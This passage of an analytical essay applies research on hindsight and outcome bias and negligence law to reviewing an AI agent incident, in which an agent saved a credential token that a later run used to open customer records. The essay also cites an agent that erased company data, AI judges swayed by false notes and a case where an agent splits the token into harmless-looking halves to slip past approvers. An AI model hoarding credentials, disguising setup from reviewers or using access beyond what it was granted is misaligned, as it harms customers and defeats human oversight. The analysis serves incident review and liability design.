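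In the last experiment, each of 111 students saw only one result. They read about a fellow student who chose between two decks of cards for both of them, and each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the mix of the other was unknown. In one pair of conditions, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let this person choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the student who lost had chosen better, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch away from it, while a red card is a reason to stay.

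### A larger replication

The first experiment's estimate is very imprecise because it had only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered a replication and analysed answers from 692 people recruited online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They used only the heart operation and showed each participant one version, as in a real review, where people see only one result.

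| Mean rating of the decision to operate (−3 to 3) | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, physician decided | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 1988, patient decided | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2023, physician decided | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2023, patient decided | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect was *d* = 1.1 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. With an effect of 1.1, a randomly chosen person who read of a success gives a higher rating than one who read of a failure about 78% of the time. An effect of 1.1 is much larger than the average of 0.39 in the meta-analysis of hindsight bias, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

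Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4 in every group. Most of the 1988 students who answered that question had said no. Many of the online participants may have been applying a standard they accept, which makes "bias" a less clear description of the effect, though the standard is a bad one when the risk is known in advance. Participants who rejected the standard still showed an effect of *d* = 0.64, but the interval was wide, from 0.21 to 1.08.

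FORRT, the replication atlas, lists this as the only replication of the 1988 paper and counts it as successful. Findings about moral judgment are less secure. The preregistered *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce an earlier finding that chance results change people's judgments of how ethical a decision was. Rating the thinking behind a decision and rating its ethics may be different tasks.

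### From a bad result to a state of mind

After a breach, reviewers also judge what someone knew or should have known. Kneer and Skoczen's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* reports ten preregistered experiments, with 2,043 people, on how a bad result affects those judgments. In the first, a strawberry farmer expects no flood and spends the money meant for flood barriers on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others read that a storm flooded the lodgings and killed three people.

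Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely (*d* = 0.66) and that the farmer had had less reason to rule one out (0.78). They agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which is how the experiment defined negligence (0.61), and they blamed her more (0.70). A statistical analysis suggested that reading about the deaths made people think the farmer should have seen a flood as more likely, which led them to judge her more negligent and so blame her more. The analysis is consistent with that order but doesn't prove it, because participants gave all these answers after learning the result.

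The effect was weaker for recklessness, defined in the experiment as being aware of a substantial risk. It was 0.33 in the flood story and close to zero, and not significant, in a second story about a driver who speeds through a crossing. An investigator of the saved token should therefore worry more about concluding too quickly that the approver ought to have known than that the approver did know. Deliberate setup requires more than awareness, and the experiments did not measure judgments of purpose.

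Kneer and Skoczen tested whether ordinary people think an accident really does show that the risk was higher, in which case these judgments might not be errors. They showed 84 people both endings side by side. About four in five gave the two farmers probabilities within five points of each other on a 100-point scale, and a similar share judged them equally negligent, so most people don't endorse the inference when they can compare the endings. Only about half, though, thought both farmers deserved the same punishment.

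Estimating the risk before learning the result reduced the bias only a little. Reading both possible endings before learning which had happened removed the significant differences in judgments of probability and negligence. So did an expert's statement that the chance of a flood had been 5%, although a smaller effect on blame remained. A panel reviewing the backup run could therefore start from a measured rate, such as how often tokens saved in notes lead to misuse. The figure has to be sound, because people seem to accept whatever number the expert gives.

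### When people call a side effect intentional

Intention is a more serious charge than negligence. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad. His best-known experiment used two stories, which Machery (2008) reprints in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment, only about profit, and starts the programme. In the other, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

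Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally, as Knobe recounts in a reply to the philosophers Adams and Steadman. According to Holton's *Norms and the Knobe effect*, follow-up studies found the same asymmetry in children as young as four and in other languages and cultures.

The meaning of the asymmetry is less clear. Adams and Steadman accepted that people talk this way but questioned what that shows. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, describes some philosophers and psychologists who think the concept of intentional action itself depends on whether an effect is good or bad, and others who explain people's answers without appealing to that concept. Knobe himself wrote that ordinary language does not settle the question, and that side effects might be unintentional even if people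 call them intentional.

Under the test of intention set out earlier, neither chairman intended the effect on the environment, because each would have started the programme for the profits even if that effect were certain to happen anyway. So a report that an agent "intentionally exposed customer records" may mean only that the exposure was bad and that the agent could have foreseen it. Reviewers need to say which meaning they have in mind.

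Knobe's chairman also knew about the harm, because the vice-president told him. A transcript of the backup run will rarely contain anything so explicit. Hindsight could lead a reviewer to assume that the agent foresaw the misuse, and the reviewer could then judge the misuse intentional because it was bad. There is evidence for each tendency separately, but these experiments did not test them together.

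### The same act by an AI and by a person

People may also judge an AI system's state of mind differently from a person's. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the losses, deserved blame and could foresee the outcome. The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI higher than the user on all three, with 80 against 42 for causation, 78 against 45 for blame and 68 against 38 for foresight.

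The second study varied how much the AI chose for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user higher ratings than the AI, even though the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the method, they gave the AI the higher ratings. Causal ratings did not differ significantly when the AI also chose the goal. The AI's foresight rating was 52 when it followed orders and 69 when it chose the method, although it did the same thing to the same accounts. Participants may have inferred what the AI could foresee from how freely it had chosen.

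In the third study, the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks.

| Whoever chose to hack the accounts | Causation | Blame | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| Person | 92 | 94 | 80 |

People judged the human more harshly than the AI for the same choice, so the study is no evidence that people are especially ready to condemn machines. They still credited the AI with a good deal of foresight. In a fourth study, mentioning a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

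All five studies used the same bad ending, so they can't show how much of the AI's rating came from the result. The stories also stated that the AI chose to hack, which investigators of a real incident have to find out. For the backup run, the most likely effect is that reviewers will assume the agent had foresight just because it decided on its own to save the token.

### Lessons that carry luck forward

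Some AI agents also evaluate their own decisions, writing a short lesson after each run and reading it before the next. Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons lead agents to make worse choices after an unlucky failure. In 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, one that had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and one that had succeeded in 50% to 70%. A scripted run used the better tool, which failed because of a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run with access to the full record of both tools.

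Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading that lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. The 11.6% average covers large differences between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is not clearly a mistake.

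Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. The instructions for writing lessons may explain this, though Nakayashiki did not test that. After a failure, the model had to reflect on why the run failed and find ways to prevent it, which assumes that something in the run was wrong. People who start an incident review by asking what the backup run did wrong make the same assumption. Adding an instruction to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction after both successes and failures, with the option of recommending no change, reduced it to 3.1%.

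These lessons are also another innocent explanation for a suspicious step. If the backup run saved the token because an earlier run had hit a random login failure and written "keep credentials in the notes", saving it would look like preparation but would be a reaction to bad luck. Investigators should therefore read what was in the agent's memory before the step.

### Judges that seem to see hidden faults

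Being told a result can also change an AI judge's verdict on another agent's run. *Grounded but Not Immune*, the source of the earlier database migration example, tested this with four judges on five sets of tasks. The judges could inspect the files, databases and tests. A false note that an expert had reached the opposite conclusion reversed up to 40% of the verdicts a judge would otherwise have got right. On four of the five sets, false reports of failure misled the judges more than false reports of success. In most of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had checked the evidence and reached the correct conclusion before deferring to the note.

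A judge can also appear to detect faults that it cannot see. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, one judge read only the request and the final reply. In one kind of hidden fault, the agent refunded a customer without checking that the order was eligible, and its reply was identical to the reply after a proper refund. The judge flagged many hidden faults only because it also flagged many correct runs, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds.

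Mohammadi's remedy is a measure called paired discrimination. Each faulty run is a correct run with one step changed. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of matching correct runs that it flags. A score of +1 means that the judge flags every faulty run and no correct one, and 0 means that it flags both equally often. On the hidden faults, the reply-only judge scored 0.

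| Judge | Planted faults flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, reads only the reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Larger model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Smaller model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The smaller model caught nearly every fault by flagging nearly everything. For the reply-only judge, subtracting one column from the other gives 28 points, but pairing each fault with a run of the same kind gives only 16. The paired figure is lower because the planted faults came disproportionately from kinds of case, such as refunds, in which this judge often flagged correct runs too.

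The models had to see the steps to catch the hidden faults, but the instruction also mattered. When the larger model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it scored +0.69 on these faults, against +1.00 when it had to check each step. Even when it checked each step, it was poor at checking the reply itself. It caught one invented promise to a customer every time, but caught three others only once in 42 attempts. The experiment used one simulated workplace and two fairly small models, so the exact scores won't carry over to other judges.

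Investigators who want to use an AI judge to find deliberate setup can test it in the same way. They can plant setup steps in ordinary transcripts and subtract the judge's flag rate on the original transcripts from its rate on the altered ones. They can also compare how often the judge labels the saved token as setup when it is told about the breach and when it isn't, as suggested earlier for human reviewers.

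## Foreseeability in negligence law and the flood experiment

The volunteers in Baron and Hershey's experiments, and in those that followed, lost nothing by judging badly, whereas courts judge past decisions with money and reputations at stake. In negligence cases, an explicit rule against hindsight requires the judge or jury to assess the defendant's conduct by what a reasonable person would have known at the time. The same rule would apply if the software company's customers sued over the approval of the saved token.

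### The elements of negligence

A negligence claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, stress that breach depends on what the defendant knew before the injury. A driver owes a duty to other people on the road, breaches it by speeding, and is liable if the speeding injures someone, whatever the driver's purpose. A careful driver is not liable, however bad the crash.

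Foreseeability affects most of these elements. People owe a duty only to those they could foresee injuring. Whether they breached it depends on how likely harm seemed, because a greater risk calls for more precautions. They are not responsible for a kind of harm that nobody would have anticipated, or for harm that happened only because of someone else's unforeseeable act.

American courts often describe breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A defendant who left out a precaution is negligent if

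*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it, and *L* the loss the accident would cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a permanent token in the notes file has a 2% chance of leading to a breach that would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000. If issuing a token that expires every night takes $300 worth of an engineer's time, it was negligent to leave the permanent one in place. If the only alternative was to rebuild the backup system for $15,000, it was not.

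*P* is the probability before the accident, but a jury has to estimate it afterwards. If knowing about the breach doubles the jurors' estimate of the odds, which is about what Fischhoff measured, 2% becomes 3.9% and the expected loss rises to about $19,600. The company that declined to spend $15,000 now looks negligent. The verdict on the $300 precaution stays the same, because omitting it was already negligent. Overestimating the probability in hindsight therefore changes verdicts mainly when a precaution costs about as much as the expected loss it would prevent.

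### A 1947 accident judged in 1954

The best-known English statement of the rule against hindsight comes from the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In October 1947, two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations on the same day at a hospital in Chesterfield. The hospital kept its spinal anaesthetic in sealed glass ampoules. Germs on the outside of the glass could contaminate the needle, so the senior anaesthetist had begun storing the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant. Phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see. Dr Graham, who gave the anaesthetics, knew that phenol would do terrible damage in the spine and had checked each ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that phenol could get in through invisible ones.

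The men's lawyers argued that the anaesthetist should have had the phenol dyed a deep colour, as some other hospitals did, because the dye would have exposed any leak. He would only have had to ask a nurse to do it. In Hand's terms, *B* was almost nothing and *L* was enormous, so even a tiny known risk would have made the omission negligent. The case therefore depended on whether a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would have known of the risk. The trial judge found that most would not. The first warning in Britain came in a textbook published in 1951, after this accident had revealed the danger.

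The appeal judges agreed that nobody had been negligent. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that hospitals that continued the practice after the 1951 warning could not complain if a court found them negligent. Even if an act was reasonable at the time, doing the same thing a few years later can be negligent, because a reasonable person would by then know of the risk.

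Published incidents make risks foreseeable to people who approve an agent's steps, as the textbook did for anaesthetists. Since the PocketOS agent erased its company's data in April 2026, it has been harder to argue that nobody could foresee an agent using a credential it happened to find. But *Roe* would not have helped the token's approver much even before then, because security engineers knew not to leave passwords in shared files long before AI agents existed.

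Denning also thought that the two men were entitled to an explanation, because patients do not normally leave a minor operation paralysed. The hospital and the anaesthetist could not avoid giving one by blaming each other. Once they had explained what happened, the only question was whether the facts showed carelessness. A company whose agent opens customer records and the developer of the model are in a similar position, and each may be tempted to blame the other. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, takes up the separate question of whether a bad outcome is itself evidence of carelessness, and argues that outcomes can be legitimate proof.

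### The kind of harm that someone should have foreseen

Somebody at the Chesterfield hospital had probably been careless, since the ampoules were strong and should not have cracked with proper handling. Denning still held that the hospital was not liable for this, because paralysis was outside the risk that the carelessness had created. Anyone who knocked an ampoule could expect that they or the anaesthetist would look for cracks, so the only foreseeable result was the loss of some anaesthetic.

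Seven years later the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) made this limit a general rule. Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound*, after the ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a dock, caught fire and did great damage. The trial judge found that the shipowners could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The dock company's own lawyers had argued that the ship must have spilled petrol because furnace oil would not have caught fire.

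The 1921 English decision *Polemis* had made careless people liable for every direct consequence of their acts, foreseeable or not. Under that rule the Australian court held the shipowners liable, even though one of its judges described the chain of events as improbability heaped upon improbability. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australian cases like this one, rejected *Polemis*, remarking that "After the event even a fool is wise." It held that careless people are liable only for the kinds of damage a reasonable person should have foreseen. The oil had also clogged the dock's slipways, which was a foreseeable kind of harm, but that did not make the shipowners liable for the fire.

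Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. Few people would have predicted that an agent working on a slow sales report would hit a permission error, search the notes and open customer records, but almost anyone could have predicted that something would misuse a password left in a shared file. The claimant only has to show that the harm was foreseeable under the broader description, not that the exact sequence of events was. But the court chooses the description after the accident, when the harm that occurred is the easiest one to name.

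### The flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether jurors can follow the rule against hindsight. They took their facts from a real accident, described in Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. In January 1959 an ice jam in Buffalo, New York, tore a freighter from its moorings. The freighter drifted downriver, pulled a second ship loose, and both hit a drawbridge that its operators had failed to raise in time. Ice piled up behind the wreckage and the river flooded for miles.

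In the experiment, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge across a river that usually freezes in winter. An operator works there around the clock for the rest of the year. The city must decide whether to hire a winter operator too, who could raise the bridge if ice or debris began to dam the river. The winter operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. Under Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the probability of a preventable flood is more than 10% a year.

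Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each watched a half-hour slide show with recorded voices. One group saw a planning committee discuss the decision and then said whether the city should hire the operator. Another group saw a trial in which a bakery owner sued the city over flood damage. The city had decided against hiring anyone, and a barge had broken loose during a sudden thaw, lodged under the bridge and caused the flood. The judge told these participants to estimate the probability from the information available when the city decided. A third group saw the same trial with an added warning.

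The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in all three versions. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels 14 times in the past 60 years, in five separate years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. An engineer described how ice and loose boats could form a dam, and had recommended that the city consider a winter operator. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in forty years, but could not remember the specific occasions.

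| What the participants saw | Participants | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 25 | 24.0% |
| Trial after the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Trial after the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

About three-quarters of the people who faced the decision in advance would have done what the city did, but 57% of those who judged it afterwards, across the two trial groups, found the city negligent. That is 33 points more than the share who would have decided differently in advance. Because the samples are small, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about 11 to 54 points, so its direction is secure but its size is uncertain.

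Participants in the trials also gave higher probabilities for the flood, mostly because more of them put it above 10%. Among those who wanted the operator, the average estimate was 16% in the hearing and 18% in the trials. Among those who did not, it was about 7% in both. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that some participants may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to match. If so, the instruction to calculate did little to constrain the verdict.

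At the start, the judge asked participants to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of ways the accident might not have happened. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine a winter without a flood, with an operator sitting in a booth for nothing. None of this made a measurable difference, but the two trial groups were so small that a moderate benefit, such as a real drop of 20 points, could have gone unnoticed.

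There are other reasons for caution about the result. Participants may have treated making a forecast at a hearing and assigning blame at a trial as different tasks, even though both groups had the same 10% threshold. The judge did not mention the claimant's burden of proof, which would have favoured the city in a real trial. Participants also decided alone instead of deliberating as jurors do. Kamin and Rachlinski reply to this last point that most civil claims settle, so in practice individual lawyers judge them.

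The larger uncertainty is which group estimated the flood's probability correctly. People may underrate dangers that have not yet occurred, in which case hindsight would bring them closer to the truth. The testimony somewhat supports the people who judged in advance. High water occurred in five of sixty years, or about 8%, and had not caused a flood by itself, although the bridge was new and ice could perhaps have dammed the water there at lower levels. Kamin and Rachlinski argue that the answer does not matter for fairness, since the law is supposed to judge defendants by what looked reasonable beforehand. That argument is persuasive when the defendant made an honest estimate from good information, but less so when a reasonable person would have looked up the past rate and found it higher than expected. A company could look up such a rate by counting how often its agents use credentials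 they come across.

### Judges and other professionals

The evidence is mixed on whether professional judges resist hindsight bias better than students. Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case and told half of them the outcome. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that those who knew the outcome thought the harm had been more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Their higher foreseeability ratings statistically accounted for the harsher verdicts. The judges were 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience.

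The judges showed the bias when they rated how foreseeable the actual harm was, but not when they rated how foreseeable it was that some harm would follow. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect the two groups understood the general question differently, because those who knew the outcome would have had it in mind. Another possibility is that a careless act makes some harm look likely to anyone, while a particular harm looks likely only to people who know it happened. An investigator could try asking for both ratings of the saved token.

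Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, analysed answers from 633 European insolvency specialists, mostly lawyers, who investigate company directors after a bankruptcy. The specialists read about a new chief executive with a risky plan to rescue a failing company, and half of them also read that the company had gone bankrupt. Those who knew about the bankruptcy rated the plan worse, at 6.19 rather than 4.83 on an 11-point scale where higher is worse. Their estimates of how likely bankruptcy had been differed much less, at 52% rather than 48%, after an instruction to ignore the outcome. They also held the chief executive more legally responsible, by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale.

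These specialists had therefore largely kept hindsight out of their probability estimates but still rated the decision lower. Baron and Hershey would call that outcome bias, so giving reviewers an accurate figure for the risk may not be enough to prevent it. The effect on ratings of the plan was almost twice as large among specialists who believed strongly in free will as among those who believed in it weakly. Strohmaier and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that a wish to punish strengthens the bias, though they used belief in free will only as a proxy for that wish.

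They also cite an experiment by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde in which judges thought a person had acted more intentionally when the result was severely bad than when it was only moderately bad. If trained judges do this with people, a reviewer may well do it with the backup run and call the save deliberate because the breach was serious.

The main contrary evidence comes from *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011). The researchers gave 900 American state and federal judges hypothetical cases in which the police needed probable cause for a search. Some judges decided in advance whether to allow the search, and others decided whether it had been lawful after learning what the police found. The two groups ruled alike, although knowing the result distorted the judges' estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed.

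The judges may have ruled consistently because the law of searches has a large body of precedent, so they could compare the facts with earlier cases instead of relying on their own sense of the odds. Negligence law has far fewer settled rules, and there are almost none for whether an approver took reasonable care over an AI agent. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways, including nationality and the kind of case. If it is right, a company would probably judge approvals more consistently under written rules about what an approver must refuse than under a general standard of good sense.

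The severity of an injury can also bias experts. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes a study in which anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases that had gone wrong. Judgments that the care had been appropriate fell by 31% when the reviewers read that the injury was permanent rather than temporary.

### Warnings and split trials

Courts can try to reduce hindsight bias by warning jurors about it or by keeping the outcome from them. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reviews earlier attempts at a warning. One instruction defined hindsight bias for mock jurors in a case against an auditor and had no effect. A longer version, which also told them that it was "inappropriate and unfair" to use information the auditor had lacked, reduced the bias. In patent cases, an instruction to avoid hindsight failed.

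Conklin thought that these warnings mostly came too late, after jurors had already absorbed the outcome, so he gave 132 online participants a warning before they read anything about the case. The cases were a political rally after which an attendee killed two politicians, and a practical joke that injured an elderly person. Participants who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at an average of 41.9%, against 56.0% for those who did not. The warning may have removed hindsight bias. But it also told participants that people tend to overestimate, so it may simply have persuaded them to give lower numbers, which would help careless defendants as much as careful ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every participant knew about the injury.

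Defendants have also tried to have experts explain hindsight bias to juries, without much success. In March 2025 the Idaho Supreme Court ordered a new trial in a case where the jury had found for an emergency doctor who diagnosed vertigo in a man having a stroke. The jury had heard an expert describe the bias, and the court held that this testimony was irrelevant. Rost, in *I’m Not an Eye Doctor, But I’m Here to Help You*, quotes the court's reasoning that jurors already know the saying "hindsight is 20/20", and objects that people can know the saying without understanding the bias. The flood experiment supports Rost on that point, because its judge quoted the saying and more than half the participants still found the city liable, but it gives no reason to think that an expert would have done better.

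Splitting a trial means that the jury decides whether the defendant was negligent before it hears about the injuries. In one mock-trial study that Peters discusses, defendants won more often under this arrangement, but the claimants who won received more money. Other results are mixed, according to Conklin. Jurors can guess that someone was hurt, since there would be no trial otherwise, and an injured claimant may have to testify in the first stage. A complete split, which hid the accident as well as the injuries, would prevent claimants from telling the jury what happened to them. Oeberst and Goeckenjan say such a split seems impossible in Germany, because only the responsible judge may limit the evidence and because negligence there requires actual harm. They suggest giving a file that stops at the defendant's decision to the expert witness alone.

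That last idea suits an AI incident. In a dispute over the token, the expert could receive the approval prompt, the transcript up to that point and the security policy then in force, and say whether to approve the step. The customers could still tell the court about the breach, and the judge would have one opinion that knowledge of the breach could not have influenced. This would work only if the expert had not read about the case in the news.

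### Rules that exclude hindsight, and their cost

Some legal rules keep evidence from jurors rather than rely on them to ignore what happened later. After an accident, defendants often fix whatever caused it, and jurors may take the repair as an admission that it should have been made earlier. The United States Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bar evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that defendants will not put off making things safer. If the software company switches to expiring tokens a week after the breach, its customers cannot use the change to show that it had been careless. They may lose their clearest evidence that the precaution was cheap and easy, but they can still introduce it if the company claims that expiring tokens were not feasible.

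Courts could also judge defendants by the custom of their trade, which exists before the accident. Peters reports that Rachlinski has proposed giving more weight to reliable customs for this reason. In most negligence cases custom is only evidence of reasonable care, which helps claimants when an entire industry is careless. In 1932, for example, Hand refused to excuse tugboat owners for having no working radios merely because other owners did without them. The customs around AI agents are very new, and some are poor. If users approve nearly all permission prompts, as Anthropic reports, a court that deferred to custom might treat approval without reading as reasonable care.

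American courts give company directors the strongest protection. Under the business judgment rule, they usually do not hold directors liable for a decision that turned out badly if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. As a result, shareholders cannot recover their losses from an honest but foolish decision. People without the rule's protection can be judged more harshly. Conklin cites a New Jersey court that in 1931 penalised the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the crash of 1929, on the ground that a crash had been "almost sure to occur". Peters notes that Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani considered extending a similar good-faith standard to doctors but recommended split trials instead.

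Peters warns against adopting such reforms simply because hindsight bias is real. Claimants also face disadvantages, including jurors who distrust their motives and the difficulty of bringing a claim at all. If hindsight bias partly offsets these, removing it alone could make verdicts less accurate overall. Peters would first try changes that favour neither side, such as requiring unanimous verdicts and letting jurors take notes and ask questions. The argument shows that the net effect is unknown, not that the two kinds of error cancel out. Even if they did cancel out overall, individual defendants who were careful could still lose.

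Economists also argue that people change their behaviour when they expect courts to be biased. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) finds that auditors who expect this bias rationally take more care than is worth its cost. According to its mathematical analysis, capping liability or holding auditors liable only for gross negligence generally does not solve the problem. Denning had similarly feared that doctors would think more about their own safety than about their patients. An approver who expects to be blamed for any breach has a reason to refuse useful steps as well as dangerous ones.

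### The people who approve an agent's steps

An approver can be negligent even if the agent intended no harm. Suppose the agent in the backup run pasted the output of a setup command into its notes with no further plan, and the approval prompt displayed a permanent token that opened all the company's storage. The approver, fifty prompts into a long session, approved it without reading. A reasonable person would have seen the danger, and unauthorised access to company data is the kind of harm that makes leaked credentials dangerous, so *The Wagon Mound* would not limit liability.

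The reverse is also possible. Suppose the agent did intend later runs to reach the customer records, and it saved the token in two halves, a week apart, each of which looked like an ordinary configuration value. If the approver saw two harmless-looking lines and had no warning that the agent might do this, approving them was reasonable. Later proof that the agent planned this would not show that the approver was negligent, because that depends on what the two prompts showed.

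The agent in the sales-report run then chose to use the token, and the company might argue that this choice, not the approval, caused the breach. Courts have long dealt with this argument in negligence cases where the later act was a crime. In a 1948 case that Denning cited in *Roe*, a decorator left a house unlocked and a thief walked in. The court held the decorator liable because theft was the obvious risk of leaving the door open. Someone else's deliberate misuse therefore does not excuse a person who should have guarded against it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the comparison is imperfect, but the fact that the intruder was the company's own software could hardly help its defence.

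Often nobody reviewed the step because a standing permission covered it. In that case, the decision to examine is the one that granted the permission, and harm that was very unlikely from any one step can be quite likely from all of them together. Suppose agents make 50,000 unreviewed writes a year, one in a thousand contains a working credential, and 2% of saved credentials lead to misuse. The company can expect about 50 saved credentials a year and a 64% chance that at least one leads to misuse. The person who set the permission could have worked this out before the run that eventually caused trouble.

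The rule may also let an approver rely on a later check, as the hospital staff relied on the inspection by the anaesthetist, Dr Graham. Claude Code's exemption for file writes inside a project depends on people reviewing the changes later. That review is a reasonable precaution in a company where people do it, but if the managers know that nobody does, it offers no more protection than Dr Graham's inspection would have if he had habitually skipped it.

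A claimant would usually sue the employer, since employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, and might also sue the developer. Nguyen and colleagues worry that talk of "rogue" agents could shield companies. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a similar concern by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. The software company could not defend itself against its customers by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable operator would have expected an agent to go looking for credentials. A court would have to decide what operators knew on the day the company gave the permission.

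## When a later event is fair evidence of an earlier purpose

Courts can go too far in excluding evidence of the outcome. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 American appeals case, a police officer ordered two men in a car to raise their hands. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead, later saying that the driver had seemed to be going for a gun. The driver was unarmed, but when his family sued, most of the judges held that the jury should not be told so, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenters thought the fact would help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

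Maggie Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* supports the dissenters. A man who makes the movement the officer described usually has a gun, so finding no gun makes it a little less likely that the man made that movement. A jury that reasons this way uses the later discovery to work out what the officer saw, without blaming him for not knowing that no gun would be found.

### What a bad result can prove about a decision

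Wittlin's rule is again the likelihood ratio, under which an outcome is evidence to the extent that it would be more likely if one side's account of the facts were true than if the other's were. She imagines 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad, where good decisions turn out well 75% of the time and bad ones turn out badly 75% of the time. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 come from bad decisions, so learning of a bad outcome should raise the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75%. If only 5% of decisions were bad, the same outcome would raise the probability to about 14%.

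The type of outcome matters more than its severity. A careful surgical team almost never leaves a sponge inside a patient, but a patient can die of a heart attack after careful or careless surgery. The sponge is therefore much stronger evidence of malpractice, although it may do less harm. Severity can also be evidence. An investment adviser whose "safe" choice loses 2% may well have been competent, while a loss of 99% suggests fraud.

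An outcome can be evidence only of facts. Wittlin gives the example of a father who takes half of his children's money to a casino and bets it all on black. Everyone knows the odds, so whether he wins has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. A juror who thinks better of him for winning shows the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured.

An outcome is also less useful as evidence of purpose when other evidence already shows that purpose. If a video shows a car running a stop sign, a witness who says the same adds little. Similarly, a breach is most useful when the agent's reasoning is missing and much less so when the transcript contains a clear plan.

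Wittlin notes that negligence cases all involve an injury. She thinks jurors should start from how common negligence is in general and then update on the injury. Investigators of AI incidents can easily count the breach twice. If they take their prior from earlier breaches, in which setup was perhaps more common than usual, the prior already reflects that something went wrong, and they should not also multiply it by the likelihood ratio for the misuse.

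### Rational updating, and updating too far

Some law-and-economics scholars argue that part of what psychologists call hindsight bias is sound reasoning. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, accepts that it is irrational to let an outcome change your estimate of what you would have predicted without it, but argues that it can be rational to let the outcome change your view of what somebody else knew, if that person was in a position to know more than you and now can't or won't tell you everything.

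He shows this with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, the other 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which urn to use. Group 1 privately sees one ball, which goes back in. Group 2 does not see it, so it should give a 50% chance that the ball was red. Then both groups see a second ball, and it is red. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so Group 2 should think the chance that Group 1 saw a red ball earlier is

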